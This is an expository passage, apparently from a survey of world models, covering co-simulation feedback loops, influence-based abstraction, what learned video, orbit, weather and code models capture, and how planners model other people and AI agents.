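Substituting the second formula into the first gives $y_1=1/2.6$, or about 0.385. But a program that connects two ready-made models may not have access to their formulas. It can then only send each model a number and read the output, so an obvious method is to pass the outputs back and forth until they stop changing. If $y_1$ starts at 0, its successive values are 0, 1, −0.6, 1.96 and −2.136. Each round multiplies the difference from the solution by −1.6, which is the product of the two slopes, 2 and −0.8. The method converges only if this product lies between −1 and 1.

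Knowing how strongly each output depends on its input repairs the method. Let $L$ be the product of the slopes and $F(y_1)$ the value that comes back after one round. Instead of accepting $F(y_1)$ as the next guess, the program uses

$$y_1+\frac{F(y_1)-y_1}{1-L}.$$

The program can find the slopes without looking inside either part. Sending in 0 returns 1 and sending in 1 returns −0.6, so $L$ is −1.6. Starting from 0, the next guess is $1/2.6$, which is exactly right because the responses are straight lines. If they were curved, the program would have to repeat the correction with new slopes.

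Feedback can also magnify small errors. Suppose the true formulas are $y_1=0.99y_2+1$ and $y_2=y_1$, so that both outputs are 100. A model of the first part that uses 0.98 instead of 0.99 is almost perfect when tested alone on small inputs, but the joined model gives 50 for both outputs. With a slope of 1, the equations would have no solution.

The diverging sequence may be the correct prediction. If the two parts in the original example are devices that read each other's output in turn, once a second, the real outputs will swing more and more widely. If the first part instead moves smoothly towards the value its formula gives, and the second follows it instantly, the outputs settle at the solution. The two formulas are the same in both cases, so a complete external model of each part would also have to include when it responds.

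### Declaring what depends on what

Engineers face these problems in co-simulation, where they connect simulators from different suppliers, such as one of an engine and one of a gearbox. The survey *Co-simulation* (2017) warns that ignoring a loop, in which a variable indirectly depends on itself, can make the error prohibitively large. It adds that finding the loops among black-box simulators takes extra information.

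The Functional Mock-up Interface is a free standard that lets suppliers provide that information. A supplier packs a model and a description of its variables into a file that other people's software can run. According to the Modelica Association's *The leading standard to exchange dynamic simulation models*, more than 280 tools support the standard.

Under the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*, the supplier can list the variables on which each output directly depends. An empty list means that the output depends on none of them. If there is no list, the user must assume that it depends on all of them. The supplier can also state the kind of dependence, for example that an input is multiplied by a constant, but this entry does not give the constant's value. Some models can also supply derivatives, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes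 slightly. For the two parts above, the derivatives would be 2 and −0.8, and the connecting program would still have to solve the loop.

*Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (2018) recommends declaring dependencies for each variable separately, because a coarser description can suggest a loop that doesn't exist. Suppose a controller has outputs $p$ and $q$, and a tank has outputs $r$ and $s$. If the suppliers say only that the controller and the tank depend on each other, the two seem to form a loop. But perhaps $r$ depends on neither of the controller's outputs, $p$ depends only on $r$, $s$ only on $p$, and $q$ only on $s$. The program can then calculate $r$, $p$, $s$ and $q$ in that order, without guessing.

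### Influences outside the interface

A declaration covers only the influences that somebody knew about. Software normally treats each memory address as a separate component that keeps its value until a program writes a new one. The main memory of most computers stores bits as small electric charges, in rows of cells that the computer has to refresh regularly. Opening and closing one row often enough between refreshes can disturb physically neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. *The RowHammer Problem and Other Issues We May Face* (2017) reports that 110 of 129 tested memory modules, made by three manufacturers between 2008 and 2014, had such errors. *Retrospective* (2023), by the team that ran the tests, reports that the industry has since changed both memory chips and the circuits that control them to mitigate the problem.

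A model that joins DRAM rows as isolated components predicts that reading one row never changes another. It can pass every test that reads and writes each row at an ordinary rate. To predict Rowhammer, each row's model must also take as input how many times the neighbouring rows have been opened since the last refresh.

Contextual equivalence does not rule out this problem. In a language that treats memory as isolated and ignores running time, reading a value once is equivalent to reading it a million times and keeping the last result. On a vulnerable chip, the million reads may corrupt another program's data if they reach the memory itself. The proof of equivalence still holds for the language, but the chip allows an influence that the language's definition leaves out.

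Parts can also fail together because of a shared cause, even if neither affects the other. Suppose each of two pumps fails on 1 per cent of days. A model that treats the failures as independent predicts that both pumps fail on one day in 10,000. Now suppose both run on the same power supply, which fails on 0.5 per cent of days, and other faults cause the rest of each pump's failures. Both pumps then fail on slightly more than 0.5 per cent of days, about fifty times as often as the model predicts. The records of one pump alone can't show how often both fail together. The modeller can correct the error by adding the power supply as a component whose output is an input to both pumps.

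### Replacing the rest of the world with a prediction

If we add every shared cause and every neighbour in this way, the model may grow until it includes most of the world. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, describe a way to avoid this, called *influence-based abstraction*. In their example, a waiter needs to know how long a dish will take, but not how the cook prepares it.

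The modeller first chooses the variables that one agent will keep track of. These must include everything that directly affects what the agent observes and the rewards it receives. The next step is to find the outside variables that act directly on these local ones, and to replace everything outside with a prediction of those few variables. If $x$ is the local state, $a$ the agent's action, $u$ the outside variables that act on the local state, and $D$ what the agent remembers, the local model is

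$$p(x'\mid x,a,D)=\sum_u p(x'\mid x,a,u)\,I(u\mid D),$$

where $x'$ is the next local state and $I(u\mid D)$ is the prediction. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that an agent can plan with this smaller model without any loss, provided the other agents' policies stay fixed. Unlike in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, the outside world may affect the local part strongly.

The memory $D$ must contain everything in the local history that helps to predict $u$. In one example, a rover on Mars drives towards a goal, and a satellite may use battery power to plan a path for it. The satellite's decision whether to make a plan is the only outside variable that affects the rover's problem. The rover's model therefore has to store only when the plan arrived, or that it hasn't arrived yet.

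Suppose there are 100 possible locations for the rover and 10 battery levels, which the satellite can read exactly. After five steps, a full model that tracks the satellite's whole history has 6.4 billion possible states, whereas the local model has 700. Calculating the prediction still requires tracking about 32 million combinations of battery level and history. But this calculation doesn't involve the rover's location, and it becomes much smaller if the satellite follows a simple rule that doesn't depend on its whole history.

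The method helps much less in another example, where two robots search a house for a lost object. The outside variable is the second robot's location, which affects whether the object has been found. If the object has been in the kitchen all along and nobody has found it, the second robot probably hasn't searched there. The first robot's model must therefore record where the object has been, as well as the robot's own route. With ten rooms, the local model has about 320 billion states after four steps, while the full model has only 82 billion. The local model shrinks to about 15,000 states, and the full one to about 3 million, if the object never moves, the robots start from known rooms and their movements never fail. Calculating the predictions still takes a lot of computation, so the method is most likely to be worthwhile when the agent must plan repeatedly against the same outside behaviour.

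Oliehoek and colleagues also explain when predicting local variables separately can go wrong. If both pumps are local and the power supply is outside, the model must predict the supply once and apply the result to both pumps. Predicting each pump separately and multiplying the probabilities would repeat the earlier mistake. Separate predictions are enough if each local variable has its own outside influences and those influences are independent given $D$.

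The prediction holds only while the satellite's behaviour stays the same. If its operators command it to save power, the rover's model will be wrong until somebody recalculates $I(u\mid D)$, much as the economist's equation went wrong when people began to expect higher inflation.

### Joining learned models

A learned world model may have no separate parts to join. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRICKS-WM* that most of these models are single predictors that mix the robot with its surroundings, so changing the robot means retraining the whole model. They instead train one module for the robot and another for the background. The robot module sends the background module a short signal (four numbers in one of their tests), and the background's next state depends only on its previous state and this signal. For a new task, they freeze the core of the background module and train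 a new robot module to work with it.

They prove that the frozen module will behave as before if the new robot module sends the same signals with the same probabilities after comparable histories. This guarantee is much narrower than contextual equivalence. A gearbox model that is correct for every motion of the crank remains correct when we attach a motor, but a guarantee like theirs would cover only a motor that turns the crank the way the original hand did.

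Their experiments with simulated robots are consistent with this limit. When they reused the background from a walking task to teach the same two-legged robot to run, it scored 746, compared with 636 and 662 for two leading systems trained from scratch for the same number of steps on the running task. Reuse between robots with different bodies was less successful, beating both systems in only one of ten pairings. Backgrounds learned with a cheetah-like robot and a hopping robot gave running scores of only 318 and 309.

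The design also avoids feedback loops by letting the robot affect the background but not the reverse. Real ground pushes back on a foot, and Zhang and colleagues rely on the robot module to learn this indirectly from images. They acknowledge that this may not be enough where objects and robot affect each other strongly. The robot module also learns the effects of the particular ground it trained on, so there is little reason to expect it to work with a background of ice.

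Testing a model with two modules does not show what happens when the number of objects changes. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features, such as familiar objects in new colours, from new combinations of objects, such as a stack of three blocks after training on stacks of two. According to the paper, relatively little work has examined how object-based world models perform on new combinations of objects.

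Contact between objects seems particularly difficult to model. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that what a model learns about movement through free space often carries over to new combinations of states and actions, but what it learns about contact carries over much less well. This happened even when the model received the relevant physical quantities directly, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation. The paper suggests that a model could handle new combinations if it had learned the correct local rule for each kind of interaction, and if the new task applied those rules only to inputs that the training data covered. Adding a third block after training on stacks of two may not meet the second condition. The contact between the top two blocks resembles one from training, but the bottom block carries twice the weight that any block carried in training.

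## What learned world models keep and what they miss

A camera can't record how much weight rests on the bottom block of a stack. Whether a learned model tracks such a quantity depends largely on what it is trained to predict. Developers have mainly trained models to predict the pixels of future images, compressed descriptions of those images, or the states of separate objects.

With any of these targets, training pushes a model to represent a latent parameter, such as mass or viscosity, only if the parameter affects something the model has to predict and the inputs contain some evidence of its value. Suppose steel and wooden balls with the same coat of paint roll into a cup, and only the steel ones tip it over. If each clip begins with the ball already rolling and the two kinds are equally common, the best a model can do is predict a 50% chance that the cup tips. If the clips first show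 the ball landing on a cushion, the dent reveals its mass, and training favours keeping that information until the ball hits the cup. If every ball in the training data is steel, the rule "the ball tips the cup" is enough to predict the training clips, but it will be wrong for wooden balls.

### Predicting pixels

A video model usually takes in one or more frames, perhaps with a text prompt or a robot's planned actions, and generates the frames that follow. Training compares these with the real frames. For many current models, it compares compressed versions that a decoder can turn back into pictures, but the aim is still to reproduce everything visible.

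A model trained to minimise squared error, and limited to a single prediction, does best by predicting the average of the possible futures. For a pixel that will be black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is mid-grey, with an average squared error of 0.25. Such models therefore produce blurred images. Diffusion and flow-matching models avoid the blur by starting from random noise and turning it step by step into one possible future.

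Pixel training also gives more weight to whatever covers more of the picture. Suppose leaves flicker unpredictably across 10,000 pixels while a small car covers 50. The leaves contribute an error of about 2,500 whatever the model does. Putting the car in the wrong place gets about 100 pixels wrong, which adds at most about 100 to the error. A model that ignored the car's motion would therefore increase its total error by at most about 4 per cent.

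### Predicting features

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a different target in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argued that a model should not spend its capacity on details that nobody could predict, and that it should be free to leave them out of its description of the scene. His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $f$ turns the visible part of a video, $x$, into a list of numbers called features. A predictor $g$ then estimates the features of a hidden or future part, $y$, and training reduces the difference

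$$\left\lVert g\big(f(x),a\big)-\bar f(y)\right\rVert,$$

where $a$ is the action, or the position of the hidden part, and $\bar f$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. If the features omit the leaves, the leaves no longer contribute any error.

But the encoder also helps to set its own target. If it gave the same features for every video, the error would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. Computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the error doesn't adjust directly, usually prevents this collapse, but it doesn't determine which details the features keep. Suppose the car reaches a junction and is equally likely to turn left or right. Features that record the turn are hard to predict, so training pushes the encoder to drop them, even though the turn matters to a pedestrian. LeCun's proposal includes an extra variable to represent such alternatives.

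Features can also keep the wrong information. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Vlad Sobal, LeCun and colleagues trained such models on videos of a moving dot in front of visual noise. The models tracked the dot well when the noise changed with every frame but failed when it stayed fixed, because fixed noise is perfectly predictable and the features could describe it instead of the dot.

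Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) with the method on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes actions into account. To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal, tries out sequences of actions in the model, and picks the one whose predicted features come closest to those of the picture. Unlike in value equivalence, where rewards determine what the model may drop, the features are learned before anyone chooses a task.

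*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* accepts that predicting pixels perfectly should not be the final goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to find out what a representation has lost. If a robot keeps reaching through a glass door, an engineer can decode the model's prediction into an image and see whether the door is there. The distance between two lists of features would not show this. An engineer can also use a full prediction to answer questions about the visible scene that nobody thought of during training. These are good reasons to have a decoder, but an engineer can train one afterwards to inspect the features, without making reconstruction the main objective.

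### Dividing the scene into objects

Object-based models take in the same frames but describe them with a fixed number of "slots", each of which should come to represent one object. A common design trains the slots by rebuilding the image from them. A second network then predicts each slot's next state from its present state and its interactions with the others:

$$s_i'=F\Big(s_i,\ \sum_{j\ne i}G(s_i,s_j)\Big).$$

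The same function $G$ handles every pair of objects, so the model doesn't have to learn each collision separately.

A model with a slot for each object doesn't necessarily store the object's mass there. When a ball of mass $m_1$ and speed $v$ hits a resting ball of mass $m_2$ in a head-on elastic collision, the second ball moves off at $2m_1v/(m_1+m_2)$. If all the balls in training have equal masses, this speed is always $v$, and the model needs only the rule that the balls exchange speeds. If the masses vary, their ratio can be worked out from one collision, since the second ball leaves at $1.5v$, for example, when the first is three times as heavy. Storing that ratio would help the model predict later collisions between the same balls, but it can do this only if its slots can carry information from one collision to the next.

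An object-based model represents the structure of the scene, but it may represent each object only by its external behaviour. A slot for the push-button lamp could store the lamp's position and whether it is lit without storing anything about the counter.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict data accurately also learns the law behind the data. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It read a series of positions and predicted the next one, choosing each coordinate from 7,000 bins. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

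Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as $Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force in our solar system, supplying the true value at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of $m_1$. The same search found the correct law for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

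This comparison is not entirely fair to the transformer. A heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path, so the transformer could infer little about a planet's mass from the positions. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 times the Earth-Sun distance, which is less than the width of one of the transformer's bins (about 0.014 in the same units). But missing masses can't explain the whole failure. If the network had assumed an average mass for every planet, its forces would still have been inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas had this property.

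They found something similar in the board game Othello, where players place tiles and turn over their opponent's. They trained networks on the moves of millions of games, then trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. This resembles grouping counts 0 and 1 of the rewired lamp because the next press leaves the lamp dark in both cases. Such a grouping is too coarse for a model that has to carry its state forward. A transformer, however, can reread all the earlier moves at every turn, so it can recompute what it didn't store.

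Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the design of the network. When positions are sorted into bins, the network starts training with neighbouring bins no more related than bins on opposite sides of the Sun. They therefore used continuous coordinates. They also added noise to the inputs so that the model would learn to recover from its small errors, and varied how many past positions it received as input.

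With 100 positions, simple linear functions of the network's internal activity recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$, where 1 is perfect) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. An approximate equation of motion shows why:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}.$$

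The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third is the pull of gravity. A model given only two positions has to calculate that pull in some form, but one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

Two positions are enough here only because every simulated sun had the same mass $M$. If the mass varied, the model would need a third position to estimate it. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who picked the network with the lower prediction error would therefore get the less precise representation of the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would work better in situations unlike its training data.

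### Video models and simple mechanics

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, an influential early test of mechanics in video models, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on up to three million clips of simulated shapes that moved steadily, collided or fell. They then tested the models on new cases within the training range, cases outside it and new combinations of familiar elements. Within the range, the predictions were nearly perfect. For balls faster or slower than any in training, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither bigger models nor more data helped much. The models did better on new combinations. When the training data covered 60 combinations of objects instead of 6, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67 to 10 per cent.

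The errors suggested that the models were copying the most similar training clip. After training only on slow and fast balls, they tended to turn a medium-speed ball into a slow or fast one. Kang and colleagues found that colour had the most influence on which clip a model copied, followed by size, speed and shape.

Those models were small, and much larger ones have appeared since. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues tested leading generators of the time by having them continue videos of real events. The best scored 29.5 on a scale where 100 is the agreement between two real takes of the same event. *Apple-π* (2026) found that newer models generally do worse when a case involves several physical laws, because each stage must start from the position and velocity produced by the previous one. They also do worse on real scenes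 than on simulated ones, although the same laws apply.

Comparing a model's video with the true path can overstate how much physics the model gets wrong. *Motion Without State* (2026) points out that changing the speed of a whole clip is equivalent to changing the strength of gravity. If a video shows a ball rolling down a track at half speed, the ball's motion would be correct under a quarter of our gravity. A model that produces this video has the wrong time scale, which is a smaller fault than having no consistent rule.

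*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that video models can learn mechanics. The researchers fine-tuned six existing video generators on 5,206 clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's motion and had to generate the lamp's, and the training objective included no physical law. Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

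Afterwards, the best model, Wan, placed the lamp with an average horizontal error of 18.7 mm on unseen cases, less than one pixel. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking midway, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases. It is unlikely to have done this by recalling memorized clips, because no training record contained such a change.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduced the slower timing of wide swings. A real pendulum takes 7.1 per cent longer to complete a swing of 60 degrees than one of 10 degrees. The nonlinear terms responsible contributed only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in training, yet five of the six models reproduced the effect when given two seconds of earlier motion. A detail can therefore contribute very little to the training error and still be learned. When the models were given just a still picture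 of a lamp released at 60 degrees, only Wan reproduced the effect, in three runs out of four. Hunyuan left the lamp motionless in mid-air because, although it had learned how a moving lamp swings, it could not infer the lamp's state from one frame.

This doesn't show that the models can infer hidden parameters. A pendulum's period depends on its length and how its mass is distributed, and the models inferred the period from the image. Total mass doesn't affect the period, and friction was the same in every clip, so the models didn't have to infer either. In tests with a rocking block, Li and colleagues also found that the models learned brief impacts less faithfully than sustained motion.

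### Scenes that look alike

*Physically Viable World Models* studies hidden parameters by changing the density, friction or viscosity of a scene's contents while keeping its appearance nearly fixed. Physics simulators provide the reference outcomes. The experiments cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which answers questions about images; the open video generator LTX-2; and V-JEPA 2.

GPT-5.5 received a picture of a ball at the top of a ramp, with a tower of blocks, one wall of jelly, two walls of jelly or a cup of water in its path. The prompts ranged from simply asking for a description to stating that an aluminium ball would roll down and hit the target. With little context, the model sometimes predicted that the ball would miss. With more, it usually identified the relevant effects, such as friction and sloshing, but was less good at predicting the result. It often failed to predict that the single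 jelly wall would topple, and it wrote that the cup might tip, whereas the cup did tip in the simulation. When asked how changes to the setup would affect the result, it was generally right about the direction of the effect, for example that honey would slosh less than water.

Some of this hedging was reasonable. In the simulation, the two jelly walls slid without falling because the table had little friction. Neither the picture nor the standard prompts indicated this, so the model could at best have given a conditional answer. The single wall is a clearer failure, because it toppled when the ball struck below its centre of mass, and the picture showed roughly where the ball would strike.

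LTX-2 has about 19 billion parameters and led one ranking of open video generators in April 2026. It received the first frame and a text description of what should happen. In the cup scene, neither the ball nor the cup moved correctly after contact, and the water behaved inconsistently. In the scene with two jelly walls, the objects never made physically correct contact.

The researchers then used V-JEPA 2 to plan how a robot should push a wall. A high push tends to tip the wall, while a low push tends to slide it. The plan for the high push roughly resembled the intended motion but did not reliably match the simulated result. When the researchers changed the wall's material to concrete but kept its appearance the same, the plan did not reliably adjust. Better features alone could not have fixed this, since both materials looked the same.

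These results are qualitative. The researchers repeated each GPT-5.5 prompt five times, left out blank responses and reported no overall accuracy. They showed two examples for LTX-2 and a few pushes for V-JEPA 2. Stronger models have appeared since, so the particular mistakes may already be out of date, but the argument about the concrete wall still applies because it depends on missing information.

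In another of the paper's experiments, a robot obtains such information by tipping a glass of unknown liquid in a fixed way and recording how fast the receiving glass fills, when the first liquid arrives, how much stays behind and how much spills. A program simulates the same pour with different viscosities and searches for the one that best matches the record. The robot then uses this value to choose how long to tilt the glass to transfer half of the liquid. It needs only this one number, not a model of the molecules that make honey thick. The liquid in the experiment was simulated, which made a close match easier. With real honey, errors in the simulator would also affect the estimate.

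### Physical quantities inside video models

A model that makes mistakes about contact may still represent other physical quantities well. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. They trained simple functions, called probes, to read physical information from each layer.

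One probe classified videos as possible or impossible. In the impossible ones, an object might vanish or change shape. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probe's accuracy rose sharply about a third of the way through the network, from about 50 per cent (chance) to between 85 and 95 per cent. Other probes could decode a rolling ball's speed from early layers, but its direction only from about the depth where impossible events became detectable. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise in accuracy, so pixel training does not prevent a network from learning such distinctions. The smaller versions did not show the rise reliably, but they also differed from V-JEPA 2 in capacity and training data, so the comparison does not show which training objective is better.

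Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks do not work like a physics engine with one stored value for each quantity. The parts of network activity that revealed direction and those that revealed impossible events overlapped no more than expected by chance. To change the direction that a probe read, the researchers had to adjust dozens of components of the activity together. Adjusting one left an error of more than 80 degrees, while adjusting all of them reduced it to less than half a degree.

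Nearby patches of video seem to matter for both abilities. When the researchers suppressed the network's attention to neighbouring moments, its accuracy on impossible events fell from 78.3 to 51.9 per cent, while its accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7 to 30.3 per cent. This is better evidence than the probes alone that the network uses the information. But speed and direction are visible in a video, unlike mass and friction, and the study did not test contact or forces.

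### Weather forecasts without process equations

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. It also uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a cell, such as the formation of individual clouds. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaces the whole calculation with a neural network. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier, and repeats this step to forecast ten days ahead. It was more accurate than the leading conventional single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

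This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need explicit equations for condensation or radiation to forecast the weather. But the network has good inputs, including temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at many heights. It was also trained on a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a conventional physical model, so that model's equations shaped what the network learned.

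In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested a similar network, Pangu-Weather, by adding local disturbances to average conditions, which never occur on any real day. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of waves that theory predicts. A strong enough patch of low pressure grew into a hurricane, but not when the researchers first removed all moisture from the air. A network that only matched whole weather maps to similar ones from the past would probably fail these tests.

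Storms stronger than any in the training data are harder to forecast. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of a network called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. They used all the data for one version and removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the three strongest, for another. The second version could not accurately forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. An average score would not have revealed this, because both versions were about equally accurate for global weather.

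Other versions were trained without the strong storms of just one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. They could still forecast category 5 storms there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The network therefore generalised to new regions but not to intensities beyond those in its training data. FourCastNet is an early design, but *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found a similar weakness in GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. For record heat, cold and wind, the conventional European model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast ranges, and the networks tended to underestimate how far a record would be broken.

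A learned weather model cannot directly predict the effect of changing something it has no input for, however well it extrapolates. GraphCast has no input for carbon dioxide, so it cannot directly predict what doubling the gas would do. A conventional model that calculates radiation can represent that change.

### Predicting a program's output or its steps

Computer programs allow a cleaner comparison, because a developer can record everything relevant that happens inside them. Suppose a program sets a total to 3, adds 4 and doubles the result. A model can learn to predict only the output, 14, or to predict the total after every line (3, 7, 14). If a developer then uses a debugger to change the total to 10 right before the last line, the second kind of model can predict the new output, 20.

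The program's text is usually part of the input, so its mechanism is visible, unlike the lamp's counter. But training may not lead the model to work through the text. If a function is named "sort" but contains a mistake that drops the last item, a model trained on outputs may predict a complete sorted list because most functions with that name return one. A model that has learned to follow each line is more likely to predict that an item will be missing.

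Meta's Code World Model (2025), a language model with 32 billion parameters, learned partly from records of the local variables after each line of a running Python program, and from records of software agents working in real computing environments. It can simulate a program step by step, and Meta's early results suggest that this helps it reason about code. Because its training combined many kinds of data, its overall coding scores don't show how much the line-by-line records contributed.

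*What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (2025) more directly compared ways of training on such records. Its models predicted the correct output for about 80 per cent of the programs in two standard collections. On runs of up to 14,000 steps, models did better when they kept and updated only the current values than when they kept a growing history of every step. One would expect this from the definition of state.

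Long runs are difficult because errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it gets every step of a 1,000-step run right only 37 per cent of the time. A model that predicts the final output directly avoids this accumulation but has to do the whole calculation without recording intermediate results.

The benefits for other tasks are less certain. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) added execution records to the training data and prompts of several code models and found the records of limited use, contrary to some earlier work. Many programming tasks may not require the model to know the value of every variable. The records are also incomplete. They may show only what a library function returns, and they normally omit how long each line took and where the computer stored the result. A model trained on them could therefore follow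 every variable correctly and still fail to predict Rowhammer errors.

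## People and AI systems as components

A world model has to predict people, and AI systems that belong to somebody else, mainly from their past behaviour. Nobody can record every step of a person's thinking, as a developer can with a running program. The model can treat each person or system as a record of responses, a holder of beliefs and goals, or a mechanism.

Suppose an office robot has to predict whether Ana will take an umbrella. A record of her responses might show that she took one on 46 of the 50 days with a forecast of rain. A model of her beliefs and goals adds that she wants to stay dry and takes the umbrella when she expects rain. A model of the mechanism would cover how her senses, memory and nerves lead her to pick it up. If the forecast is for sun but water is running down the windows, the record may contain no similar day, but the model of her beliefs and goals predicts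 that she will take the umbrella if she has looked outside. If she has just had a sedative, the robot needs some knowledge of how sedatives affect the brain to predict what she will do.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting an agent's behaviour from its beliefs and goals. Someone who takes this stance works out what the agent ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act rationally on both. Dennett applied it to chess computers, which an opponent can predict best by assuming that they want to win. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce.

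A model of a person's beliefs and desires lies between an external and a structural one. It has inner variables, and a modeller can change one and keep the rest. For example, if Ana buys a raincoat, she still expects rain but has less need of the umbrella. However, the modeller infers these variables from behaviour. Ana may instead carry the umbrella on wet days because a friend always forgets hers. This explanation fits the 50 days of observations just as well, but it means the raincoat makes no difference. Dennett also didn't require a belief to correspond to a separate part of the brain. He thought attributing beliefs was justified if it predicted behaviour well, so failing to find a "rain belief" in Ana's brain would not refute the model.

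### Merging models of other agents

Planning among other agents is difficult partly because they might believe so many different things. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP to describe this problem. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent makes decisions with only indirect evidence about the state of the world. In the interactive version, that state includes models of the other agents. *Intentional* models give another agent beliefs, preferences and rationality, while a simpler, *subintentional* model might just predict the agent's next action from how often it has chosen each action before.

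In a standard example, two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. Each agent can open a door or listen for a growl, which is an unreliable clue, and may also hear a creak if the other agent opens a door. There are six combinations of growl and creak, so one model of the other agent can become six after one step and 7,776 after five.

The planner can reduce this number by merging models that are *behaviourally equivalent*, meaning they lead to the same actions now and after every possible series of observations. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) traces the idea to *Exact solutions of interactive POMDPs using behavioral equivalence* (Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006). It proves that the planner can keep one model from each group of equivalent models, give it the group's total probability,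 and still find the same best plan. The other agent's beliefs affect the planner only through that agent's actions, just as the lamp's counter affects a user only through the light.

In one case, the other agent might assign a probability of 1, 5 or 50 per cent to the tiger being behind the left door. At 1 or 5 per cent, it follows the same plan, listening once and then opening the left door if the growl comes from the right, so the planner can merge these two models. At 50 per cent, it also listens first, but after a growl from the right it listens again.

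Zeng and Doshi also tried merging all models that lead to the same current action. This leaves at most three groups, because there are only three actions, but it is generally an approximation. Agents in the same group hear the same growl but then act differently because they started with different beliefs. The probability of each next action therefore depends on the mix of beliefs in the group, much as the broken machine's chance of repair depended on the mix of faults.

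Even an exact merger is safe only for the observations the planner has considered. In the usual version of the game, finding the gold earns 10 points, meeting the tiger loses 100 and listening loses 1, so an agent with one move left should open the left door if it thinks the chance of a tiger there is below 10 per cent. Two agents that put the chance at 1 and 5 per cent would both open it. Now suppose each agent gets a hint from a passer-by whom the planner left out, and the hint is five times as likely when the tiger is on the left as when it is on the right. The first agent's estimate rises from 1 per cent to about 5, so it still opens the door, but the second's rises from 5 per cent to about 21, so it listens instead.

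Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that agents' beliefs change only through what they observe, and that no agent can alter another's model directly. A developer who retrains an AI system does alter its model directly. Two systems that behaved identically before may respond differently to the same retraining, so a planner who had represented both with a single model would have to represent them separately again.

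### Ruling out an agent's choices

A planner who knows another agent's beliefs and goals can calculate what it will do. Prediction is harder for an observer who has seen only the agent's choices and their results, and Bellot and colleagues work out how much such an observer can predict. Their example is the medical case with treatments A and B, except that an AI system now makes the choice. The observer has seen how each treatment works in ordinary patients and wants to know which one the AI will choose for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

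They make two main assumptions. The first is that the AI is competent, meaning that it chooses whatever its own causal model of the world predicts will work best. The second is that it is *grounded*, meaning that this model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each treatment in the environment where the observer has watched the AI. They do not claim that the AI contains such a model as a separate part, only that its choices fit one, as with the intentional stance.

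These assumptions are not enough to predict the AI's choice. Either of the two mechanisms in the earlier table could be its inner model, since both fit all the observations. For patients on the drug, the AI would choose B with mechanism 1 and A with mechanism 2.

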